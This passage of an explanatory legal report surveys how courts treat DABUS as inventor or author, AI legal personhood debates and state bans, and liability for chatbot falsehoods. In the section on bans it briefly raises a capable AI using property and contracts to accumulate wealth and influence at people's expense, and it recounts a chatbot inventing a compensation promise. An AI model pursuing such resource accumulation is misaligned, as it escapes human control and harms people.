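Two days later an Australian judge, Justice Jonathan Beach, did give reasons, and they are the most developed judicial case for recognising an AI inventor. *Commissioner of Patents v Thaler* (2022), in which the Federal Court of Australia reversed his decision, sets them out at length. Beach reasoned that "inventor" is an agent noun, a word for whatever performs an action. "Computer" once meant a person who did calculations and now means a machine, and "dishwasher" can mean either. Nothing in the Patents Act expressly excluded machines, and Parliament had recently added a clause stating that the Act's object was to promote economic wellbeing through technological innovation. He thought that refusing patents for inventions without a human inventor would defeat that object.

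Beach dealt with ownership separately. DABUS could not apply for a patent or hold one, but Thaler owned and controlled DABUS and possessed what it produced, and Beach thought this could be enough for Thaler to derive title to the invention. He also pointed out that officials decide whether an invention is obvious by comparing it with existing technology, not by asking what the inventor was thinking, so it makes no difference to that test whether a person or a machine had the idea.

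Beach's ruling assumed machine agency only in the sense of autonomy. He did not need DABUS to have intentions, and he denied it legal capacity. He also said that copyright requires a human author, whereas patent law does not require a human inventor. Bui reports that in *Acohs v Ucorp* an Australian court had denied copyright to works created with a computer's intervention because they lacked a human author. So although Beach was the one judge who accepted an AI inventor, he did not think his view of machines settled whether AI-generated pictures could have copyright.

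On 13 April 2022 five judges of the same court unanimously allowed the Commissioner's appeal. Section 15 of the Act allows a patent to go to the inventor, to someone who takes the right from the inventor, or to a deceased person's representative. The appeal judges read these as one chain that must begin with a human being, because something without legal identity cannot assign anything. They supported this reading with the history of patents since 1624, in which the right to a monopoly originated in "human endeavour". They also said that Beach had decided which policy was desirable and then treated it as the purpose of the statute.

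Australia gave opposite answers within nine months, on the same facts and under the same Act. National attitudes cannot have changed that quickly. The answers differed partly because Beach gave more weight to the Act's purpose, and the appeal judges to its structure and history. The judges' views of technology may also have played a part. Beach wrote several pages on neural networks and AI in drug research, using material that neither side had put in evidence, and concluded that the law should reflect the reality that machines were already producing patentable results. This is the best example in the comparison of a judge's picture of AI influencing an outcome, but Beach was one of six judges who ruled on the question.

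#### One British judge, two statutes

In *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2023), the UK Supreme Court unanimously held that an inventor under the Patents Act 1977 must be a natural person. Lord Kitchin's judgment used the Act's definition of an inventor as the "actual deviser" of the invention. Only that person, or someone who claims through them, can be granted a patent, and Thaler's ownership of the machine did not entitle him to one.

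Lord Kitchin said that whether the law ought to allow patents for machine-generated inventions was a question of policy, and that he had to decide only what the 1977 Act meant. He accepted for the purposes of the appeal that DABUS had created the container on its own, since nobody had investigated whether that was true. He avoided the words "devise" and "invent" when describing what it had done, so as not to prejudge the issue.

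The same judge had decided the copyright case *Nova v Mazooma* in 2006, when he treated a programmer as the author of any images that the computer had generated. In the patent case, he found that nobody could claim an invention a computer had generated. The copyright statute has a rule that assigns a human author to a computer's output, and the patent statute has no equivalent. This difference is enough to explain the two results, though his view of computers might also have changed in the 17 years between them.

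The British judges disagreed about the patent office's role, and again not about DABUS. In the Court of Appeal, Lord Justice Birss agreed with his colleagues that a machine could not be an inventor, but he would still have let the applications proceed. His reasons were that Thaler had honestly stated who he believed the inventor was, and that he thought it was not the patent office's job to judge whether that belief was legally sound.

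Lord Kitchin added that the outcome "might well have been different" if Thaler had claimed to be the inventor and to have used DABUS as a "highly sophisticated tool". The Australian appeal judges similarly noted that, although the parties had agreed that Thaler was not the inventor, inventorship is a question of law, and nobody had explored whether this invention had a human inventor. They therefore rejected Beach's fear that refusing to accept DABUS as an inventor would leave every AI-generated invention without protection.

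#### Changing the name in Germany

In Germany Thaler did put the alternative to the judges. The Federal Court of Justice's *DABUS* (2024) deals with four versions of his application, which he had ranked in order of preference:

| What Thaler asked for | Result |
|---|---|
| Name DABUS as the inventor, care of Thaler | Refused, because only a natural person can be an inventor |
| Name no inventor | Refused, because the law requires one |
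| Name Thaler, and state in the description that DABUS created the invention | Refused, partly because it left the inventor unclear |
| Name Thaler, "who prompted the artificial intelligence DABUS to generate the invention" | Accepted |

The container, the machine and the law stayed the same, but the result changed with the wording of the claim about who invented the container. This is the clearest evidence that an applicant's choice of whom to name can decide a case. The accepted version mentions DABUS, but as something Thaler used. The judges called this mention legally irrelevant because it did not cast doubt on who the inventor was.

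The judges justified naming a human by saying that no system known to science searched for technical solutions without any human preparation or influence, so a person who had contributed could always be found. They did not say which contribution is enough. Owning the system might be, or the person might need to have done something closer to the invention, such as training the system for the task, starting the search or selecting from the results. Patent officials do not check whether the named person qualifies, so the ruling did not establish that Thaler was the inventor.

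German judges and officials have therefore been more accommodating to AI users in patent law than in copyright. A person who significantly influenced the overall success of an invention can be its inventor, even if their contribution was not inventive on its own. The man with the three logos in Munich had also influenced the result, but for copyright his creative elements had to dominate it. A single national attitude to machines would not explain both rules. The difference makes sense if copyright rewards personal expression and patent law rewards technical solutions, which officials judge against earlier technology.

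Switzerland's Federal Administrative Court also considered how autonomous AI is (Bundesverwaltungsgericht, 2025). It noted the widespread view that AI systems cannot yet recognise problems and develop solutions without a human contribution. It listed the typical contributions as supplying the data, training the system, using it and recognising the value of its output. The court added that as systems become more autonomous, the human contribution shrinks and becomes harder to identify. Thaler had asked the court to accept DABUS as the inventor or, failing that, to allow an application that named no inventor or named him as the owner of the software. After the hearing, the court asked for evidence of how someone had got DABUS to produce the invention. In the British and Australian cases, the parties had agreed on the answer or assumed it.

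#### India's two decisions in one year

India refused Thaler's patent on 15 April 2026, four and a half months before the copyright registrar found him to be the author of the tunnel picture. Neeraj Kumar Meena, the assistant controller who decided the patent case, discussed the nature of machines more than most judges have. He wrote that AI systems lack "independent volition, intention, or consciousness in the legal sense" and so cannot take responsibility for declarations. But his main argument concerned legal capacity. Under the Patents Act, an inventor must be able to hold and assign rights and have representatives who can act after the inventor's death, and DABUS meets none of these requirements. Thaler's agent had suggested at the hearing that the AI could sign a proof of right if necessary, but this did not help the application.

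Meena had a separate reason to refuse the application. Earlier containers had interlocking surfaces, and Thaler had no test results showing that a fractal pattern worked better than the known shapes. The application would have failed for lack of an inventive step even if Thaler had named himself as the inventor.

The two Indian decisions reached different results but treated DABUS the same way. Both officials held that it was not a person, and that owning a machine does not by itself give someone the rights in what it produces. The results differ because the Copyright Act has a clause on computer-generated works and the Patents Act does not. The European Commission IP Helpdesk's *India’s Patent Office Rejects AI as Inventor in Landmark DABUS Decision* (2026) concludes that applicants can still pursue AI-generated inventions if they identify a human inventor. How much that person must have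 done is unsettled, and Thaler has appealed. Intepat's *USPTO AI-Assisted Inventorship Guidance vs India’s DABUS Position* (2026) reports that on 30 July the Delhi High Court gave the patent office's side six weeks to reply.

Only the United States looks like a simple case. In *The Final Word*, Schneider (2026) reads its copyright and patent rulings as both treating AI as a tool, not a creator. According to Intepat, the patent office's November 2025 guidance compares AI systems to laboratory equipment and bases inventorship on whether a human formed a definite and permanent idea of the complete invention. American officials thus look for a human mind behind both pictures and inventions. This could reflect a national attitude, but it could equally reflect the statutes, because the Patent Act describes inventors as individuals.

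The consistency check has a limit, because a country could treat DABUS's pictures and inventions differently and still have a stable view of machines. It could coherently grant DABUS's owner a right in the pictures but not in the inventions because a patent is a stronger monopoly. Copyright stops people from copying a picture, while a patent can also stop someone who came up with the same container independently. Such a difference would still count against using the country's copyright law to find out its view of machines, since the law would reflect a belief about how strong a monopoly should be.

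### Whom do people credit?

Laws and judgments record the reasoning of a few officials, while experiments with ordinary people test more directly whether seeing a machine as an agent changes who gets the credit. The best-known began with an AI-generated portrait that Christie's sold for $432,000 in 2018. In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (2020), Ziv Epstein, Sydney Levine and colleagues asked people to divide credit and responsibility for such a work among those involved in making it, including the artist, the technologist who built the system and the crowd whose work had trained it. People who differed in how human-like they thought the AI was also tended to divide the credit differently.

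The researchers then described the AI to some participants as a tool and to others as an agent. The agent description made people see the system as more human-like, so they assigned less responsibility to the artist and more to the technologist. Because the researchers controlled the wording, the study is evidence of cause and effect, which comparing national laws cannot provide. But the participants were laypeople reading short descriptions, not judges applying statutes over several years.

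The participants' reactions in the experiment suggest that a court that takes machine agency seriously would be less generous to the system's user, because the more the machine seems to act by itself, the less of the result seems to be the user's. The Beijing judges reasoned similarly, since Li's claim depended on the model having no will. The U.S. Copyright Office's comparison with a hired painter follows the same reasoning. By attributing agency to their own systems, Thaler and García Báez weakened their most promising claim.

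In a later study of copyright, *Public Opinions About Copyright for AI-Generated Art* (2025), Gabriel Lima, Nina Grgić-Hlača and Elissa Redmiles held an AI art competition with real prizes. Of the 432 participants, some generated images and others judged them. Participants were most likely to name the user, and the artists whose works had trained the model, as authors and copyright holders. They thought that AI art took creativity and effort but not skill, and they rated their own images more favourably than other people's. None of the nine countries in the table gives the training artists a share of the copyright in an output, so public opinion, at least in this sample, differs from the law in all nine on this point.

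Few studies compare countries. In 2020 Yuheng Wu, Yi Mou and colleagues compared American and Chinese reactions to poems and paintings by AI and by people, and found that the Americans were more critical of the AI's work. That fits the contrast between American refusals and *Li v. Liu*, but the study measured how good people thought the works were, and a person can dislike a poem and still think that somebody owns it. No prominent study has asked matched samples in several countries who the author of an AI output is and compared the answers with each country's law.

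Two government consultations give rough evidence of public opinion, and they count against a link between that opinion and the law. Most respondents who addressed the question opposed the existing protection for AI outputs in Britain and accepted its absence in the United States, so opinions were similar even though the laws are opposite. Both groups were self-selected, so they can't be taken to represent the public.

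A better test would be to show people in New Delhi, Washington, Beijing and London the same account of the tunnel picture, varying only whether it describes DABUS as a tool or an agent. If the wording changed answers by a similar amount in all four cities, something other than attitudes to machines would have to explain the differences between their laws. If Indian participants credited Thaler under both descriptions and American participants did not, national attitudes would be a much more plausible explanation than the legal record now suggests.

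## How might these decisions affect the debate over legal personhood for AI?

None of the judges and officials who ruled on AI outputs had to decide whether an AI system ought to be a legal person, but writers on personhood cite their rulings anyway. In *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026), Matthew Liebman, a law professor who specialises in animal rights, observes that no court or jurisdiction has recognised an AI as a person, apart from a doubtful case in Saudi Arabia. His footnote cites *Thaler v. Perlmutter* as holding that an AI cannot hold the copyright in works it creates. The D.C. Circuit actually held that a machine cannot be the author. Owning property is one of the main things legal persons can do, so Liebman's wording makes a ruling about the word "author" sound like a ruling about personhood.

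### A status that comes in parts

The usual definition of a legal person is "a subject of legal rights and duties", as the American jurist John Chipman Gray wrote in 1909. He thought that having either was enough. Visa Kurki, a Finnish legal philosopher, calls this the orthodox view. On this view, a legislature could make a river or a computer a legal person by giving it a right or a duty, regardless of its characteristics.

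Kurki objects that the orthodox view does not fit how the law treats babies and animals. If rights protect a person's choices, as some philosophers think, then babies have no rights, yet the law treats them as persons. If rights protect interests, as others think, then animals have rights, because cruelty laws protect their interests, yet judges do not treat them as persons.

Kurki therefore describes personhood as a bundle of capacities and protections, including owning property, making contracts, suing, answering for wrongs, and not being someone else's property. No single item is necessary or sufficient. The table below applies this idea to several cases, mostly using Liebman's account of it.

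| | Can it own property? | Can it make contracts? | Can it be liable? | Does the law call it a person? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult of sound mind | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Baby | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Company | Yes | Yes, through people | Yes | Yes |
| Pet | Only through a trust, where state law allows | No | No | No |
| Enslaved person in the United States before abolition | No | No | Yes, for crimes | Usually not |
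| AI system today | No | No | No | No |

A legislature can grant some of a person's legal rights and duties without the rest. Companies, for example, own buildings and pay fines, but they cannot vote, and their shareholders own them. The law can also impose the duties alone, as the history of slavery shows. In 1859 Chief Justice Roger Taney held that an enslaved woman was a "person" under a law against stealing mail, so the government could prosecute her although she had almost none of a person's rights.

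If the bundle theory is right, nobody can usefully answer whether AI should be a legal person until someone specifies which capacities that status would include. A status that only lets an injured customer sue an AI's insurance fund has little in common with one that includes the right to vote.

### Solum's trustee

Lawrence Solum, an American law professor, asked in 1992 whether an AI could be a legal person. His article *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* considers two cases. In the first, an AI serves as a trustee, managing property for another person's benefit. In the second, an AI claims constitutional rights for its own sake.

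The main objections to an AI trustee are practical and don't depend on whether the AI has feelings. A trustee must pay back money they lose and use judgment when something happens that the trust document doesn't cover. Solum thought insurance might deal with the first problem, and that the second depended on how capable AI became.

The claim to constitutional rights does raise that question. Solum considered critics' claims that a machine must lack things such as a soul, consciousness, intentions and free will. He concluded that if an AI behaved in the right way, and science showed that the processes behind its behaviour resembled those of a human mind, there would be very good reason to treat it as a person.

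Copyright could fit either a practical or a personal case for AI personhood. Companies already hold and license copyrights for practical purposes, whereas the moral right to be named as an author protects a personal link to the work. García Báez asked the Mexican authorities to give him the economic rights and to give the AI system Leonardo the moral rights, which it was less able to use.

### Would a machine author have to be a person?

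When a court refuses to call a machine an author under copyright law, it does not follow that the machine is not a person, even if authors must be persons. That requirement only means that a machine that is not a person cannot be an author. The Indian registrar found that DABUS was not a legal person under existing law and left it to Parliament to decide whether it should become one. Such a ruling takes the machine's legal status as given, so citing it as a reason to keep that status would be circular.

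Granting an AI system legal personhood would not by itself make it an author, because Mexican and American law require a human creator even when the claimant is a company, which is already a legal person.

If a court did name DABUS as the author of the tunnel picture, the law would normally give it the copyright, but DABUS could not license the picture or sue anyone who copied it. Someone would have to hold the rights on the machine's behalf, and the law might then have to recognise the machine as a person for that arrangement to make sense.

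Thaler's patent cases suggest that naming an AI as an inventor would not make it a legal person. The South African patent lists DABUS as the inventor without making it a person. In Australia, an appeal court rejected Justice Beach's reasoning, but it still shows how a judge can separate inventorship from ownership of the patent, which Thaler has always sought.

Moral rights are the exception. If the law gave DABUS a right to be named, rather than merely allowing Thaler to name it, the right would belong to the machine. On the orthodox view, which Gray held, that one right would make DABUS a person. Kurki sees personhood as a bundle and would say DABUS had only one item from it, much as a dog has some protection from cruelty without being a person.

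An AI system that ran a company's daily business could have much of the practical control that comes with owning a copyright, without being declared a legal person. In the United Kingdom and, on the registrar's reading, in India, a company can be the author of a computer-generated work. The AI could therefore decide which pictures to generate, and the company would own them. People would still be formally in charge, because company law in both countries requires human directors.

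### Which passages might judges quote later?

Some of the decisions contain broad statements about machines that lawyers could quote in a future personhood case. They are most likely to quote the claim in Justice Batres's draft in Mexico that even a conscious AI could not express feelings in a work. The Indian patent official's remark that AI systems lack volition and consciousness "in the legal sense" would also be useful to an opponent of personhood.

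These statements would be weaker authority on AI personhood than they sound. A Mexican judge could follow Batres on authorship and still treat an AI as a legal person for some other purpose, as the law already does with companies. The Beijing judges limited their comment on free will to generative models at the present stage. Judge Millett went further and left future machines to Congress, so anyone who quoted her sentence about machines lacking minds would also have to address her discussion of the android Data.

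The method of the American ruling may matter more than any sentence in it. According to Liebman, judges who refused to treat animals as persons relied on dictionaries, the historical exclusion of animals, and evidence that a statute's drafters had human beings in mind. Millett used similar evidence to interpret "author". A judge interpreting "person" in some other statute could cite her opinion as a recent example of this method, and would probably reach a similar result.

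Liebman also thinks judges are too ready to leave questions of personhood to legislatures. His criticism concerns common law, where judges develop the rules themselves and have some responsibility for what "person" means. It does not fit the copyright cases well, because the judges in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* were interpreting a word that Congress had chosen.

His worry about legislatures has more force, because several have acted on AI personhood since 2017.

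### Europe's electronic persons

The European Parliament came closest to proposing a legal status for machines. On 16 February 2017 it passed a resolution, by 396 votes to 123, that asked the European Commission to consider several ways of compensating people harmed by robots. These included compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and, in the long run, a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, which would make the robots themselves responsible for compensating for any damage they caused.

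The proposal aimed to give robots a duty rather than a benefit, and it did not depend on their having minds. In April 2018 more than 150 specialists in AI, law and ethics published an open letter against it, arguing that it overestimated what robots could do and would let manufacturers escape responsibility. The Commission, which drafts EU legislation, did not take up the idea.

The Parliament reversed itself on 20 October 2020. In a resolution on AI and liability, it concluded that AI systems did not need legal personality, because nearly all the harm they cause can be traced to someone who built, deployed or interfered with them. In a resolution on intellectual property passed the same day, it called giving AI legal personality inappropriate and warned that doing so would weaken incentives for human creators.

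This is the clearest link between the copyright and personhood debates in any legislature. The Parliament rejected personhood partly because it feared the effect on human authors, not because it inferred from a ruling against machine authorship that machines should not be persons. Thaler had filed his applications by then, but the reason the Parliament gave concerned economic competition rather than the nature of DABUS.

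In October 2017 Saudi Arabia announced at an investment conference that it had granted citizenship to Sophia, a humanoid robot. The government never published any document to support this, and Liebman thinks it was probably a publicity stunt.

### The American bans

American state legislators have mostly tried to rule out legal personhood for AI. Since 2022, legislators in 12 states have introduced bills to do so, and four states have enacted them, according to *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (Alexander and Caviola, 2026).

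| State | Measure | Main effect | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | House Bill 720 (2022) | Nobody may grant personhood to AI, animals, environmental elements or inanimate objects | Law |
| North Dakota | House Bill 1361 (2023) | Defines "person" for the purposes of state statutes | Law, in a weaker form than its sponsors proposed |
| Utah | House Bill 249 (2024) | No governmental entity may grant or recognise personhood in 11 kinds of thing, including AI | Law since 1 May 2024, under challenge in court |
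| Tennessee | Ban on AI personhood | Bars AI from legal personhood | Law by September 2026 |
| Oklahoma | House Bill 3546 (2026) | Similar to Idaho's law | Passed the House 94–2, then died in the Senate |
| Ohio | House Bill 469 (2025–26) | Bars personhood and declares AI nonsentient | Still in a House committee in April 2026 |

Alexander and Caviola count North Dakota among the states that ban AI personhood, but Liebman does not. The original bill would have prohibited personhood for both AI and corporations. Legislators removed the prohibition and instead passed a general definition of "person". The definition guides how the state's statutes are interpreted but does not forbid recognising new kinds of person.

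Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) lists artificial intelligence first among the things that cannot be granted legal personhood, along with land, weather, atmospheric gases and astronomical objects. Tony Rost, who runs an organisation concerned with AI consciousness, notes in The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* that bills in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri copied Utah's 11 categories.

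Oklahoma does not have a ban, though Rost's article and others that mention its lopsided House vote of March 2026 can give the impression that it does. BillTrack50's *HB3546* (2026) shows that the bill reached the Senate on 24 March, became available for a full Senate vote on 21 April, and was dead by 14 May.

Ohio's bill goes furthest. Under Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*:

- AI systems would be "nonsentient entities" for all purposes of state law, and nobody could treat them as having consciousness or self-awareness.
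- An AI could not marry a human being or another AI.
- An AI could not be a director, officer or manager of a company.
- An AI could not own property, including intellectual property.
- Anything of value that an AI generated would belong to the person responsible for its "development, deployment, or operation".
- An AI could not be liable for harm, and the bill sets out which people and companies would be.

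The bill's rule on AI output resembles the British rule on computer-generated works, because it assigns ownership whether or not the owner created anything. Like the British rule, it also leaves the owner unclear when several parties are involved. Maya operated the image generator, one company deployed it and another developed it, and the bill does not rank them. The bill could not give any of them a copyright in the lighthouse picture, because copyright is federal law. For the same reason, no state ban could stop Congress from making a machine an author.

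The bill also defines "emergent properties" as unanticipated behaviours that nobody specifically programmed, although no later section uses the term. The drafters evidently accepted that AI systems can do things their makers did not plan, and although they denied these systems a mind and legal capacity, they did not deny them autonomy.

According to the Ohio House of Representatives, *House Bill 469* had gone no further than the House Technology and Innovation Committee. It will lapse unless both houses pass it before the 2025–26 session ends.

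### Rivers, religion and blame

Copyright seems to have played little part in the American bills. *Can AI Be Conscious in Ohio*, a report on the bills, lists the sponsors' motives as religious belief, accountability for harm, child safety, and a reaction against the movement to give legal rights to nature, and does not include the copyright cases among them.

The earliest personhood bans were mainly about nature. Tammy Nichols, the Idaho representative who proposed the first one, told a committee that groups were using personhood to stop people from exploiting natural resources. She also warned colleagues about orangutans with legal rights, a tree that owned itself, and brothels staffed by robots. Her bill, House Bill 720, reached the Idaho Legislature on 1 March 2022, nine months before ChatGPT's release. The Idaho Freedom Foundation, a conservative group, supported it, arguing that the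 right to own property includes animals, natural resources and technology.

In Utah, a court case about animal rights rather than authorship helped prompt the ban. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an American group that seeks legal rights for animals, had asked New York's highest court to release an elephant called Happy from the Bronx Zoo. The court refused in 2022, but two judges dissented. The Utah sponsor, Walt Brooks, cited the case as one reason for the ban, according to the Nonhuman Rights Project (2025). So an unsuccessful claim can lead a legislature to rule out legal personhood. Thaler's claims could have had the same effect, but these legislators gave them less attention than Happy's case. In Washington State, a legislator proposed a ban three months after one city's voters gave rights to the Snohomish River.

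Legislators have cited religion and human dignity in support of both older and newer bills. When Kalantry (2025) asked Nichols in *Legal Personhood of Potential People* why she had included AI, Nichols replied that natural rights are rooted in human dignity and the Creator, "not algorithms". Thaddeus Claggett, who sponsored Ohio's bill, has invoked *imago dei*, the doctrine that human beings alone bear God's image. Cody Maynard, who sponsored Oklahoma's bill, appealed to the Declaration of Independence in the Oklahoma House of Representatives' *Maynard AI Safeguards Pass First Committee* (2026).

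Maynard also wanted to ensure that "companies can't shift off any accidents onto the AI" (Straight Arrow News, *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*). This has become the most common practical argument against AI personhood, and it appeals to both parties. One of the nine sponsors of Oklahoma's bill was a Democrat, and in September 2026 a Kentucky Democrat, Adrielle Camuel, announced a bill to confirm that AI is not a person and cannot shield anyone from criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*). Liebman found, however, that the supporters of the Idaho and Utah laws shared a conservative outlook.

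These motives involve different views of machines. Claggett's argument is about what a machine could ever be. Maynard compared AI to a hammer, which is close to how American copyright law treats a computer. The worry about blame doesn't depend on any view of machines, since a company could use an AI person to avoid blame whether or not the AI had a mind.

### The case for the bans

The strongest reason to rule out personhood for AI is that it could protect the people who build and sell AI from liability. When a company harms someone, the victim can usually recover only the company's assets, not its shareholders'. Kalantry argues that the same could happen with AI. If the law held a self-driving car responsible for an injury, the victim might get no compensation because the car owned nothing. Some scholars reply that the law could require each AI to have insurance or its own funds. Kalantry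 answers that the developer might provide too little, and will always have more money than the AI.

Another reason for the bans is that software is easy to copy. If AIs could be legal persons, a company could create a million of them overnight, each able to hold a bank account or, if the law went that far, vote. A capable AI that pursued its own goals could also use property and contracts to accumulate wealth and influence at people's expense. Alexander and Caviola, who oppose the bans, acknowledge both risks. They add that a sufficiently powerful AI might gather resources without legal status. That is true, but it does not make it wise to help such an AI by granting it that status.

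Supporters of a ban can also argue that it takes away no rights, because AI systems have none now, and that a clear rule saves courts from dealing with speculative claims.

The bans on AI personhood do less to assign responsibility than their sponsors suggest. AI is already not a legal person, so a company cannot currently shift legal responsibility to it, and a law that only repeats this leaves the difficult questions unresolved. Ohio's bill at least tries to allocate responsibility among developers, owners and users, which Idaho's and Utah's laws do not.

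### The case against

Critics complain that the sponsors' reasons are inconsistent. Kalantry's interviews and reading of the record suggest that legislators in Idaho and Utah equate persons with genetic human beings. Brooks told colleagues that "a person is a person, and a tree is not". Yet both states treat companies as persons, and Idaho's statute expressly preserves their status. Kalantry prefers a theory by the law professor Jessica Berg, under which a non-human can qualify either because it has morally relevant interests, such as avoiding suffering, or because its personhood benefits people. Companies pass the second test. Kalantry thinks that current AI passes neither, so she reaches the same result as the legislators for different reasons. Her criticism of the legislators' speeches is fair, but it doesn't show that the rule is wrong. A legislature can consistently grant personhood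 to companies because they are useful and deny it to AI because it is risky.

A better objection is that the laws don't provide for any review. Rost notes that none of the laws and bills he examined has a sunset clause, which would end the law unless legislators renewed it, and none requires a scientific review. He suggests a ten-year limit, or a duty to reconsider if a body such as the US National Academies found that the science had changed. He is wrong to write that these laws settle the question permanently, because a later legislature can repeal them with an ordinary vote. But old rules tend to stay in force, as the British provision on computer-generated works has.

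Rost's deeper concern is that some bills declare what AI is like, as well as how the law should treat it. He cites a survey in which 582 AI researchers gave a median estimate of a 25 to 30 percent chance that AI systems would have some form of inner experience within a decade. Ohio's bill would decide this question for every future system. In *Ohio's AI personhood ban risks outlawing the future*, Alexander and Simon (2025) contrast this with the American model law on brain death, which relies on medical criteria that experts can revise. They also point out that the law stops people from marrying animals without denying that animals have feelings.

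The Ohio approach is weak because legal personhood does not depend on sentience. Companies are legal persons although they feel nothing, and the law denies personhood to animals that can feel pain. Ohio could therefore deny AI personhood without declaring it nonsentient, and the declaration would not be enough to deny it. Including it only adds a claim that could turn out to be false.

Alexander and Simon are less convincing when they suggest that the bill might stop a veteran with an AI-driven artificial limb from marrying. The bill defines AI very broadly, but it bars the AI system from being a spouse, and the veteran would still be a natural person.

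Some opponents of a broad ban on AI personhood think personhood could make AI safer. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, whose work Alexander and Caviola summarise, argue that advanced AI systems should be able to own property and make contracts. An agent with goals of its own would then have something to lose by breaking the law, because a court could take its money or cut off its computing power. The agent would not need to be conscious, just as a company responds to fines without feeling them. However, companies respond because the people inside them fear losing money or going to prison, and nobody knows whether an AI would respond to a fine the same way. Alexander and Caviola accept that the idea needs testing. They propose narrower bans on particular things, such as AI voting or AI marriage, while research continues.

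The bundle theory supports this approach, since it treats personhood as many separate choices. It also shows how much the existing bans leave unclear. In its complaint against Utah, the Nonhuman Rights Project (2025) argues that anything that can hold even one legal right is a person, so banning personhood bans every right. On Kurki's view, Utah could still give an AI or an animal a few legal protections without making it a person. Utah already lets people leave money in trust for their pets.

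### The challenge to Utah's law

The Nonhuman Rights Project and a Utah lawyer, Joel Ban, filed that complaint on 29 January 2025. No AI company or developer is a plaintiff, although AI comes first on Utah's list. The plaintiffs argue that the legislature has taken over the courts' job of interpreting the law, breaching the separation of powers in the Utah constitution. They also rely on three other clauses. According to *NhRP argues Utah court must allow H.B. 249 lawsuit to proceed* (Davis, 2025), they are not asking the court to rule that any animal or machine has rights.

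On 21 March 2025, the state asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the plaintiffs lack standing, meaning that the law has not injured them in a way that entitles them to sue. It also argued that personhood is a political question and that the law does not violate the constitution (State of Utah, 2025). Two weeks later, the plaintiffs replied that Utah's courts might never recognise a non-human person, but that this is very different from a law forbidding the courts to do so.

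Legislatures often change judge-made law, so the plaintiffs will find it hard to show that Utah's could not do so here. Their argument would be stronger if a judge had to decide whether "person" in the constitution covered something on the list, because an ordinary statute cannot control what a constitution means. The standing objection may prevent the court from reaching either point. The case was still pending when Rost wrote in June 2026.

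## Who answers for the harm an AI's output does?

Sponsors of the American bans on AI personhood often say they want to stop companies from blaming machines for harm. Two customers have brought claims against companies whose chatbots gave them false information. The customer in China lost and the one in Canada won, but neither decision treated the chatbot as something that could owe money.

Copyright law decides who is credited with a work, and liability law decides who must pay when something causes harm. China's Copyright Law links the two for companies by making a company that counts as a work's author responsible for it as well. If the law generally worked this way, whoever owned an AI's output would also pay for the harm it caused.

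### The promise that did not bind

*AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay* (Li, 2026) describes a case that began on 29 June 2025, when a man named Liang asked a chatbot about a university for his sibling's application. The chatbot gave wrong information about one of the university's campuses and repeated the mistake when Liang objected. It then generated the sentence "If the generated content is incorrect, I will compensate you 100,000 yuan". After Liang pasted in the official admissions information, the chatbot generated text admitting the error and suggesting that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He did, asking for 9,999 yuan.

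The court dismissed the claim in December 2025, and neither side appealed. The judgment was still unpublished in February 2026, according to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), so commentators rely on the court's summary and on press reports. The fullest press report is 宋 and 吴's *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026).

In Chinese law a promise binds someone only if it is a declaration of intent, an outward sign that the person means to take on a legal obligation. The judges gave four reasons why the chatbot's sentence was not one:

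1. An AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot make a promise of its own or act as the company's agent, representative or messenger.
2. The company had not used the model as a tool for setting or communicating an intention to pay.
3. Given ordinary social attitudes and business habits, Liang could not reasonably rely on a randomly generated promise.
4. Nothing showed that the company had ever agreed to be bound by what the model generated.

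Liang lost this part of the case because the company had set up its chatbot to answer questions and had never decided to offer anyone 100,000 yuan. The chatbot's lack of legal status could not have decided the case by itself. A ticket machine is not a person either, but the railway has to honour the tickets it sells, because the railway set it up to sell them.

### How the judges assessed the provider's fault

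Liang also argued that because of the false information, he lost a chance to apply and had to pay to check facts and go to court. The judges had to choose between product liability, under which a manufacturer pays for harm caused by a defect even if it was careful, and ordinary fault liability, under which the claimant must show that the defendant was careless.

The judges applied fault-based rather than strict liability because China's rules on generative AI classify it as a service, and because a general-purpose chatbot has no specific use against which its quality could be inspected. They added that a chatbot's answers are not highly dangerous in themselves, that providers cannot sufficiently foresee or control them, and that strict liability might hold back the industry. Judge Xiao Wan, who commented on the case, warned of a "chilling effect" if courts imposed heavy liability at an early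 stage.

The argument about foresight would excuse too much if it stood alone, because the company chose to release a program that it knew would sometimes be wrong. The judges dealt with this by describing what a careful provider does about errors it cannot predict one by one:

- **Illegal or harmful content.** Providers have a strict duty to screen it out. Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University, describes this as a duty to achieve a result, so generating such content is enough to show fault.
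- **Warnings.** Providers must tell users prominently that answers may be wrong, and must give an immediate warning where important interests are at stake.
- **Accuracy.** Providers must use the technical measures that are usual in the industry, but need not guarantee correct answers.

The company had put notices on its welcome page, in its user agreement and beside the chat. It also used retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program looks up documents before it answers. The judges found that these measures amounted to reasonable care. They also found no evidence that Liang had lost anything, or that the false answer had affected anyone's application.

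The ruling leaves providers open to some claims about false answers. CTILS reports that the judges expected more of services in health care, counselling and emotional companionship, and it considers the outcome uncertain if a false answer led to a user's death or mental injury. 人民法院报, the courts' newspaper, mentions another case in which a Chinese court held a provider liable after its AI invented criminal charges. A false criminal record damages a person's reputation, which the law protects more strongly than money someone might have saved.

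### Air Canada and the bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022. Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives, and it replied that customers could apply within 90 days of buying a ticket, even after travelling. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt bought full-price flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back and applied in time, but did not get the discount.

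In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, "including a chatbot". Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this argument "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was simply part of the airline's website.

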